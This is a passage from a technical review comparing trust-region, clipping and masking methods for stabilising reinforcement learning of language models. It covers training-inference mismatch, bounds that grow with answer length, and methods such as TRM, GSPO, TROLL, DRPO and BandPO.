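Zhang and colleagues describe the gate as a soft trust region. They prove that changing an outcome's probability p by a small amount d produces a KL divergence of at least d²/(2p(1 − p)) nats. For a change of 0.01, this minimum is 0.0002 nats at p = 0.5 and 0.005 nats at p = 0.99, 25 times as much. The same change in probability therefore moves the policy further when the model is confident in its answer.

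But training changes a network's internal scores, and the same change in score affects a probability near 1 much less than one near 0.5. If the log-odds change by a small amount z, the KL divergence is about ½p(1 − p)z², which is 25 times smaller at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5. Zhang and colleagues reply that the Adam optimizer rescales gradients, so even small ones can produce sizable steps. However, Adam rescales each weight's gradient after it has been combined across the batch, so it does not restore the influence of a single confident token.

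The gate has no anchor, and it does not limit how far the policy can move when it learns from an answer that passes. It filters the training data, so it affects distance only indirectly. Once the policy becomes very confident on some prompts, the gate stops training from making its answers to those prompts more or less likely.

It matters which answers the gate removes. When Zhang and colleagues discarded the same share of answers at random, training collapsed within 100 steps. It also collapsed when they gated only confident answers with positive advantages. The full method's gate removed 24.7% of tokens. About half of these had an advantage of zero, so they would have contributed nothing. Of the rest, 88% had negative advantages.

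Like Qi and colleagues' minimal rule, LGPO prevented collapse mainly by blocking penalties on text that the model considered likely, although only the minimal rule measures how far the policy has moved. The evidence for LGPO comes from models with at most 3 billion weights, and its results depend on the threshold. Training collapsed early with a looser gate, and with a stricter one the model learned less before training became unstable too.

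### Removing the mismatch itself

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* tests the mismatch more directly by removing it and leaving out the bound. Its sampling software, VeXact, uses the same code as the training software and always adds numbers in the same order, so the two programs produce bitwise identical probabilities.

The first comparison used REINFORCE with one update per batch and no clipping. A 30-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model trained with standard sampling software improved until step 280. Its training reward then fell from 0.57 to 0.26, and its math competition score from 0.29 to 0.07. With VeXact, the same training reached a reward of 0.75 and a competition score of 0.53. A dense model with 1.7 billion weights was also much more stable with VeXact.

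This contradicts the general claim that training at small learning rates needs a trust region. It also offers another explanation for why GRPO collapsed with one update per batch, which Zhang and colleagues attributed to the missing bound. Running their Countdown experiment with VeXact would help distinguish between the two explanations, though GRPO might not succeed with VeXact as REINFORCE did.

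The second comparison used GRPO with clipping, four updates per batch, and problems from the test set that Qi and colleagues used:

- **VeXact:** The reward stayed around 0.93.
- **Standard software, recomputed anchor:** The reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 in the first 650 steps, partly recovered, then dropped to nearly zero after step 1,665.
- **Standard software, rollout anchor:** The reward fell to about 0.40 but did not reach zero.

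The rollout anchor worked better than the recomputed one, as in Qi and colleagues' experiments, but it did not keep training stable. The two studies used different models, and this one used ratio clipping instead of a divergence limit, so either difference could explain the result.

Even with the right anchor, the training software computes the gradient from its own version of the policy. An update can then raise a token's probability in that version without raising it in the version that generates answers. In a check of the first ten training steps, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the direction opposite to the sign of their advantage. With VeXact, all moved in the right direction.

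A developer watching KL divergence could miss the problem. With the recomputed anchor, the estimated KL from the old policy stayed almost flat for the first 700 steps, while the reward was already falling. The estimate compared two sets of probabilities from the training software, so it left out the difference between the training software's probabilities and the sampling software's.

VeXact loses some speed because fixing the order of operations rules out some optimizations. The GRPO runs with VeXact still had clipping, so they do not show that bounds are unnecessary when the algorithm reuses each batch.

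### Smaller steps

The mismatch depends on how the model is trained as well as on the software. In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-weight model at a learning rate of one millionth. The gradients had been growing, and around step 300 the mismatch rose sharply just as accuracy collapsed. With a learning rate ten times smaller, the mismatch stayed low and accuracy did not collapse, but the model learned more slowly.

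A learning rate of one millionth permits larger updates than one might expect, because Adam moves each weight by close to that amount even when the gradient is small, and it moves billions of weights at once. Lowering the rate tightens the limit on every update, whatever its source.

A low learning rate slows early training, so they waited for a warning sign before reducing it. The average length of the model's answers tripled within a short period around step 100, well before the collapse. They used the timing of this surge to decide when to start halving the rate, and chose step 204 for the 4-billion-weight model and step 160 for an 8-billion-weight one. The rate could fall to as little as a tenth of its starting value. Both runs then stayed stable and reached a higher peak accuracy.

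They suspect that training drives the weights into regions where small rounding errors have larger effects. If so, the mismatch distorts the gradient, and the resulting damaging updates increase the mismatch further. This feedback loop would explain why exact arithmetic, a limit measured from the rollout policy, and a smaller learning rate can each prevent the same collapse. No experiment has yet tested this explanation by tracking the curvature of the loss alongside the mismatch.

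### Precision, routing and correction weights

Higher numerical precision reduces rounding errors. Most training uses BF16, a 16-bit format with a wide range but only two to three significant digits. FP16, also a 16-bit format, has about one more significant digit. Qi and colleagues had earlier recommended FP16 to stabilize training, but *Beyond Precision* reports that changes in precision did not prevent collapse. In Yu and colleagues' tests, FP16 improved average accuracy by only 0.03 to 0.3 percentage points.

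Another remedy, routing replay, records which experts the sampling software selected and makes the training software use the same ones. This removes routing mismatches but not other rounding differences. In Qi and colleagues' large runs, DPPO without replay did better than GRPO with it, and adding replay improved DPPO further. DPPO's limit and routing replay therefore seem to address partly different problems.

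A third approach leaves the mismatch in place and corrects for it by multiplying each token's gradient by a weight. The weight is the token's probability in the training software divided by its probability in the sampling software. Exact weights can be extremely large, so most methods cap them.

Yu and colleagues found that a fixed cap acts mostly on uncertain tokens. If the log-odds differ by 1 between the two programs, the weight is 1.86 for a token with a probability of 0.5 in the training software, but only 1.02 for one at 0.99. Their method, calibrated importance sampling (CIS), sets the cap at 1 + 2.3(1 − p), where p is the token's probability in the training software. The cap is 2.15 at p = 0.5 and 1.02 at p = 0.99.

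They trained three mixture-of-experts models on grade-school mathematics and measured accuracy on five benchmarks, averaging three runs:

| Correction | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.9% | 35.2% | 67.8% |
| None | 31.0% | 35.8% | 68.3% |
| FP16 | 31.0% | 36.1% | 68.5% |
| Fixed cap on weights | 31.4% | 36.0% | 69.1% |
| CIS | 34.8% | 37.2% | 69.9% |

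The uncorrected models still improved on average, so these results are evidence about accuracy more than about preventing collapse. But some of the corrections caused a collapse. With a fixed cap of 1.13, average accuracy on the first model fell to 8.9%, far below its level before training, even though the cap reduced the weights of about as many tokens as CIS did (4.3% against 3.8%).

Results for fixed caps also vary between studies. In *Beyond Precision*, a cap on each token's weight was the only correction of this type that prevented collapse. In Qi and colleagues' test, capping the ratios made collapse happen sooner. In the VeXact study, a cap worked well when combined with a rule that discarded whole answers with too much accumulated mismatch. The weights differed between studies, since Qi and colleagues' ratios also included the policy's movement during training. A cap that helps against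 mismatch alone may therefore remove useful corrections when the policy has also moved.

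## Long answers: limits per token and limits per sequence

GRPO and DPPO test one token at a time, but a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it receives a reward. Small changes add up over that length, so the limit that would guarantee improvement becomes far stricter than any limit in use. Some newer methods test the whole answer, and others correct tokens whose probabilities have changed too much. In their designers' tests, these methods trained more stably than ratio clipping, although none uses a limit nearly as strict as the theoretical one. Tight limits also stop useful but rare tokens from becoming common.

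### How the penalty grows with length

Qi and colleagues' bound for language models has the same form as TRPO's. The new policy's expected reward is at least the rollout policy's, plus the surrogate gain, minus

2ξT(T − 1)α²,

where T is the number of tokens, ξ is here the largest absolute reward, and α is the largest total variation (TV) at any token. The proof follows TRPO's, but without discounting. For rewards between 0 and 1, the two policies' texts differ before token t with probability at most (t − 1)α, which causes an error of at most 4α × (t − 1)α at that token. Adding these errors over all T tokens gives 2T(T − 1)α².

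Doubling the length therefore roughly quadruples the penalty. With ξ = 1, a penalty of 0.1 allows the following TV at every token:

| Tokens in the answer | Largest TV |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0022 |
| 1,000 | 0.00022 |
| 4,096 | 0.000055 |
| 16,384 | 0.000014 |

The TV limit of 0.15 that kept Qi and colleagues' runs stable is about 2,700 times the value for 4,096 tokens.

The exact correction, which multiplies the importance ratios of all the tokens, does not avoid the problem. If all 4,096 ratios are 1.001, the product is 60. If they are all 1.01, the product is 5 × 10¹⁷, even though a clip width of 0.2 would leave every ratio unchanged. Ratios above and below 1 cancel only partly. If each ratio is 1.05 or 1/1.05 at random, the product is typically too large or too small by a factor of around 20.

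### Tighter bounds

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a bound that grows more slowly. Their example has 4,096 tokens, a largest possible reward of 1, and a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 nats at any token. The original bound then allows an error of 1,677. They reduce it by replacing (t − 1)α, the limit on how often the two policies' texts differ, with smaller estimates:

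- A probability cannot exceed 1, but (t − 1)α does after about 140 tokens. Capping it at 1 lowers the bound to 114.
- The KL divergence between the two policies' texts is at most (t − 1)δ, where δ is the limit at each token. Pinsker's inequality turns this into a TV of √((t − 1)δ/2), which grows only with the square root of the length. The bound falls to 35.
- The KL divergence over a whole answer limits the difference at every position. If it is only 0.01 nats, the bound falls to 8.2, and separate measurements of TV can reduce it to 4.1.

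A bound of 4.1 still guarantees nothing in this example because it is more than four times the largest possible reward, although Li and colleagues call the result non-vacuous. The last reduction also assumes that the average token's KL is about 40 times smaller than the largest. Without that assumption, an error below 0.1 requires a KL limit of about 3 × 10⁻⁷ nats, compared with 6 × 10⁻⁹ under the original bound.

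### Dropping whole answers

All of these bounds depend on the largest divergence at any single token, which a limit on the average does not control.

Li and colleagues argue that neither clipping nor dropping tokens can control how much the sampling and training policies disagree. In a mixture-of-experts model, the sampling and training software can choose different experts for the same token, giving it a probability of 0.001 in sampling and 0.9 in training. The ratio is then 900, and if the advantage is negative, PPO does not clip it, so a numerical error produces a huge gradient. Dropping that token's gradient prevents the damage, but the two policies still disagree by the same amount, so the bound's condition is still violated.

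Their alternative, Trust Region Masking (TRM), works on whole answers:

1. Save the probabilities that the sampling software gave to every token in the vocabulary at each position.
2. Compute the training software's probabilities for the same positions, and the KL divergence between the two.
3. If the largest KL in an answer exceeds δ, drop the whole answer.
4. Divide the total gradient by the number of answers in the batch, including the dropped ones.

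A second version tests the average KL over the answer instead of the largest.

Dropping an answer does not bring the policies closer together either, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the rule does not create the guarantee. The theorem requires the KL to stay within δ in every text the policy could produce, so the bound applies only when TRM has nothing to drop. They therefore treat the share of answers kept as a warning sign and recommend keeping it above 70%. They also derive a guarantee that does not need this condition, but it subtracts the share of dropped answers from the gain. With 30% dropped, the estimated gain would have to exceed 0.3 plus other error terms, on a scale from 0 to 1, to guarantee an improvement.

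Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-weight model on mathematics problems. Adding ratio clipping to token-level importance weights widened the gap between the sampling and training software and lowered the score on a competition test. Two versions of TRM kept the gap bounded and the score rising, one limiting the largest KL to 0.05 nats and the other limiting the average KL to 0.001 nats. With these limits doubled, each version failed on its own, but the two worked together. This is weak evidence, because the experiments used only one model and Li and colleagues don't state how many runs they did. The limit of 0.05 is also 500 times the value in their worked example, so the bound does not explain why training was stable.

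TRM also discards long answers more often than short ones. If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the limit, TRM keeps 95% of answers with 500 tokens, but only 66% of those with 4,096 tokens and 19% of those with 16,384. Hard problems often need long answers, so this can remove the data that matter most. Li and colleagues propose variants that average the deviation over the answer, which removes most of this bias but weakens the link to the bound.

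### One ratio for the whole answer

*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) introduced GSPO, which clips whole answers instead of individual tokens. GSPO multiplies the ratios of all T tokens in an answer and takes the T-th root, which gives their geometric mean. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) notes that without the root, the ratio would grow exponentially with length. If 4,096 tokens each have a ratio of 1.001, their product is about 60, but their geometric mean is 1.001. GSPO weights every token in the answer by this mean, and if the mean is outside the clip range on the side the advantage favors, the whole answer loses its gradient.

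GSPO limits the geometric mean of a sequence's token ratios, which restricts average drift but does little to limit the largest change. One token with a ratio of 900 among 4,095 unchanged ones raises the mean only to 1.0017. Averaging also makes GSPO less sensitive to rounding differences between the sampling and training software. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* suggests that developers could therefore use the sampling software's probabilities without recomputing them.

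The GSPO paper reports better stability and performance than GRPO, especially for mixture-of-experts models, and credits the method with improvements in Alibaba's Qwen3 models. *Beyond Euclidean Clipping* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) independently compared the two methods on four small models, using the same data and number of training steps. GSPO's average score across seven mathematics contests was 0.8 to 3.6 percentage points higher than GRPO's on all four models.

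GSPO's clipping seems to matter more than its importance weights. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model using GSPO's clipping, with and without the importance weights. The learning curves mostly overlapped.

GSPO's drawback is that it cannot treat the parts of an answer differently. According to *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences*, GSPO also often needs a narrow clip range to stay stable, which can slow learning. *HISPO* (2026) divides each answer into segments, as a compromise between single tokens and whole answers.

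### Projecting each token back into the region

*TROLL* (Becker, Freymuth and colleagues, 2025) keeps the limit on single tokens but enforces it more exactly than clipping does. When the new policy's distribution at some position is too far from the old one in KL divergence, TROLL replaces it in the objective with the closest distribution that meets the limit.

The projection finds that distribution by taking a weighted average of the two policies' log-probabilities, then rescaling the resulting probabilities so that they add up to 1. For example, if the old policy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the new policy gives them 0.5 each, the projection with a limit of 0.05 nats gives them about 0.79 and 0.21.

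TROLL computes gradients through the projection, so a token beyond the limit still contributes to learning, whereas clipping would discard its gradient. But the projection changes only the distribution in the objective, so the network's output can remain outside the trust region. A second term in the objective therefore pulls that output toward the projected distribution, which strongly encourages the next policy to stay within the limit but doesn't guarantee that it will.

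A full projection would have to store about 152,000 values per position for a Qwen3 model. TROLL keeps only the most likely tokens, since 5 to 10 of them usually hold more than 99.99% of the probability.

With GRPO, TROLL's success rates were roughly 3 to 10 percentage points higher than clipping's in mathematics and 7 to 18 points higher in programming. The mathematics gains held when the two methods were compared at equal numbers of updates and at equal training time, so extra computation does not explain them. TROLL also improved results with PPO, Dr. GRPO and GSPO, and trained some models that clipping completely failed to train. These comparisons support replacing the clip, but TROLL's limit does not shrink as answers get longer, so it does not solve the theory's length problem.

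### Smooth penalties

DPPO's cutoff prevents updates from pushing a token's probability further once it has moved too far, but it does not reverse the change. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* proposes DRPO, which replaces the cutoff with a gradual penalty. Let d be the size of the change in the sampled token's probability since the rollout policy. DRPO multiplies the token's gradient by 1 − d/δ if the update would increase the change, and by 1 + d/δ if it would reduce it.

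With δ = 0.15, an outward update keeps two thirds of its strength at d = 0.05 and none at d = 0.15. At d = 0.30, the update is multiplied by −1, so it pushes the token back. *Simple Policy Optimization* applies the same idea to the importance ratio instead of d, but the ratio has no upper limit, so a rare token can receive a very large weight. In one model, 7.8% of sampled tokens had a probability of at most 0.01.

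DRPO's designers compared it with GRPO, DPPO, the ratio-based penalty and training without a bound. They tested six combinations of model and numerical precision, and within each combination every method used the same data and number of steps. DRPO matched or exceeded the best accuracy among the other methods in all six. GRPO and the ratio-based penalty often collapsed at low precision. Without a bound, accuracy fell during training in three of the six combinations, including a drop from 25% to 17% on a 4-billion-weight model.

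DRPO's advantage over DPPO is less certain. The main comparison used a DPPO threshold of 0.15 throughout, but in the lowest-precision runs DPPO did better with a threshold of 0.6 and matched DRPO. The paper does not report the number of runs per setting.

The printed setting of δ = 12.5 also conflicts with the paper's explanation, which attributes most of the gain to the push back toward the region. A probability cannot change by more than 1, so the factor would stay between 0.92 and 1.08 and never become negative, as the push requires. If the software instead multiplied d by 12.5, the boundary would be at 0.08 and the explanation would make sense, but the printed formula puts almost no bound on training.

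### What tight limits cost

A stricter limit can slow learning even when it keeps training stable. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* found that training without a bound sometimes did better than training with a hard limit. In *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL*, every method did worse with a KL limit of 0.05 nats than with 0.15, across four combinations of model and precision.

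Because ratio clipping is strict on rare tokens, it can also reduce exploration. *DAPO* (2025) reports that in early runs with PPO and GRPO, the policy's entropy fell quickly and the answers to some prompts became nearly identical, which leaves GRPO little to compare.

*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces the loss of entropy to the upper limit on the ratio. The lower limit raises entropy, but when the two limits are equally wide, the upper limit has the stronger effect, even with random rewards. This fits Chen and colleagues' coin-flip experiments, in which entropy fell with clipping and rose without it.

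DAPO raises the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28. It leaves the lower limit at 0.8 because lowering it would let training push tokens' probabilities to zero, so that the policy stops sampling them. With the higher upper limit, a token at 0.01 can reach 0.0128 in one batch instead of 0.012. The difference compounds, so a good token that reaches the limit on every batch rises from 0.01 to 0.5 in 16 batches instead of 22.

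The wider limit raised entropy in DAPO's runs, and *Scaling Up RL* (2025) found the same in a separate long training run. But the wider limit does not guarantee stable training. In *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL*, GRPO with this limit was unstable in all four settings and collapsed in two.

Higher entropy also does not ensure that a model explores usefully. Cai and colleagues gave trained 8-billion-parameter models up to 128 attempts at each problem in a mathematics contest. The GRPO model solved 53% of the problems and the DAPO model 40%, although DAPO's entropy was much higher.

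### Limits that depend on a token's probability

Two 2026 methods set a different ratio limit for each token. *BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a KL limit on the whole distribution and calculates the highest and lowest probabilities the sampled token could have within that limit. These extremes occur when the probabilities of all other tokens change by the same factor, so each one solves an equation with one unknown. A computer can solve the equation quickly or look up the solution in a table.

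Cai and colleagues use a simpler formula. For a small change, a token with probability p and ratio r adds about ½p(r − 1)² to the KL divergence. At a ratio of 1.2, a token with probability 0.8 adds 0.016, while one with probability 0.01 adds only 0.0002. Their method, RIPO, gives every token the same allowance, so the clip width is √(δ/p).

The table shows how far a token's probability can rise before each rule removes its gradient, using the settings from the main experiments.

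| Rule | Token at 0.01 | Token at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Clip width of 0.2 | 0.012 | 0.96 |
| DAPO's upper limit of 1.28 | 0.0128 | No limit |
| RIPO, δ = 0.05 | 0.032 | No limit |
| BandPO, KL limit of 0.05 | 0.078 | 0.905 |

Cai and colleagues trained all methods for 300 steps on the same problems. The scores are average accuracy on the seven contests:

| Method | Llama, 3B weights | Qwen3, 1.7B | Qwen3, 4B | Qwen3, 8B |
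|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 6.4% | 11.2% | 25.7% | 28.5% |
| DAPO | 7.4% | 12.4% | 27.1% | 30.6% |
| GSPO | 7.2% | 13.3% | 26.8% | 32.1% |
| RIPO | 8.6% | 15.4% | 30.1% | 38.5% |

Each test was run eight times, which measures noise in the test but not how much the results would vary if the training were repeated. The smaller gaps between methods may therefore be due to chance.

RIPO's advantage over GRPO probably comes from its looser limits on rare tokens. Cai and colleagues attribute part of RIPO's success to tighter limits on common tokens, but at δ = 0.05 the clip width is at least 0.22 for every token, which is wider than the usual 0.2. Looser limits worked only when they applied in both directions. When they made the upper limit much wider than the lower one, entropy exploded, and accuracy on one contest fell from 43.8% to below 29%.

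Li, Wang and colleagues compared BandPO with GRPO on four models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. They ran every experiment three times and used the same data and batch sizes for every method. Average accuracy on three contests was 2.4 to 4.4 percentage points higher with BandPO than with GRPO, whose runs on the smallest model repeatedly collapsed around step 340. On a 3-billion-weight model, entropy settled near 0.2 with BandPO and 0.02 with GRPO, although the two clipped a similar share of tokens. BandPO tightens the limit on common tokens, and when the researchers loosened only that limit, accuracy fell on all four models, by 0.2 to 1.5 points.

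They also varied the KL limit on two of the models. On the 3-billion-weight model, a limit of 0.05 nats gave an average accuracy of 22.0%, compared with 20.4% at 0.03 and 20.3% at 0.10. The 7-billion-weight model also did best at 0.05, but its scores varied less relative to its accuracy, so the size of the limit seems to matter more for smaller models.
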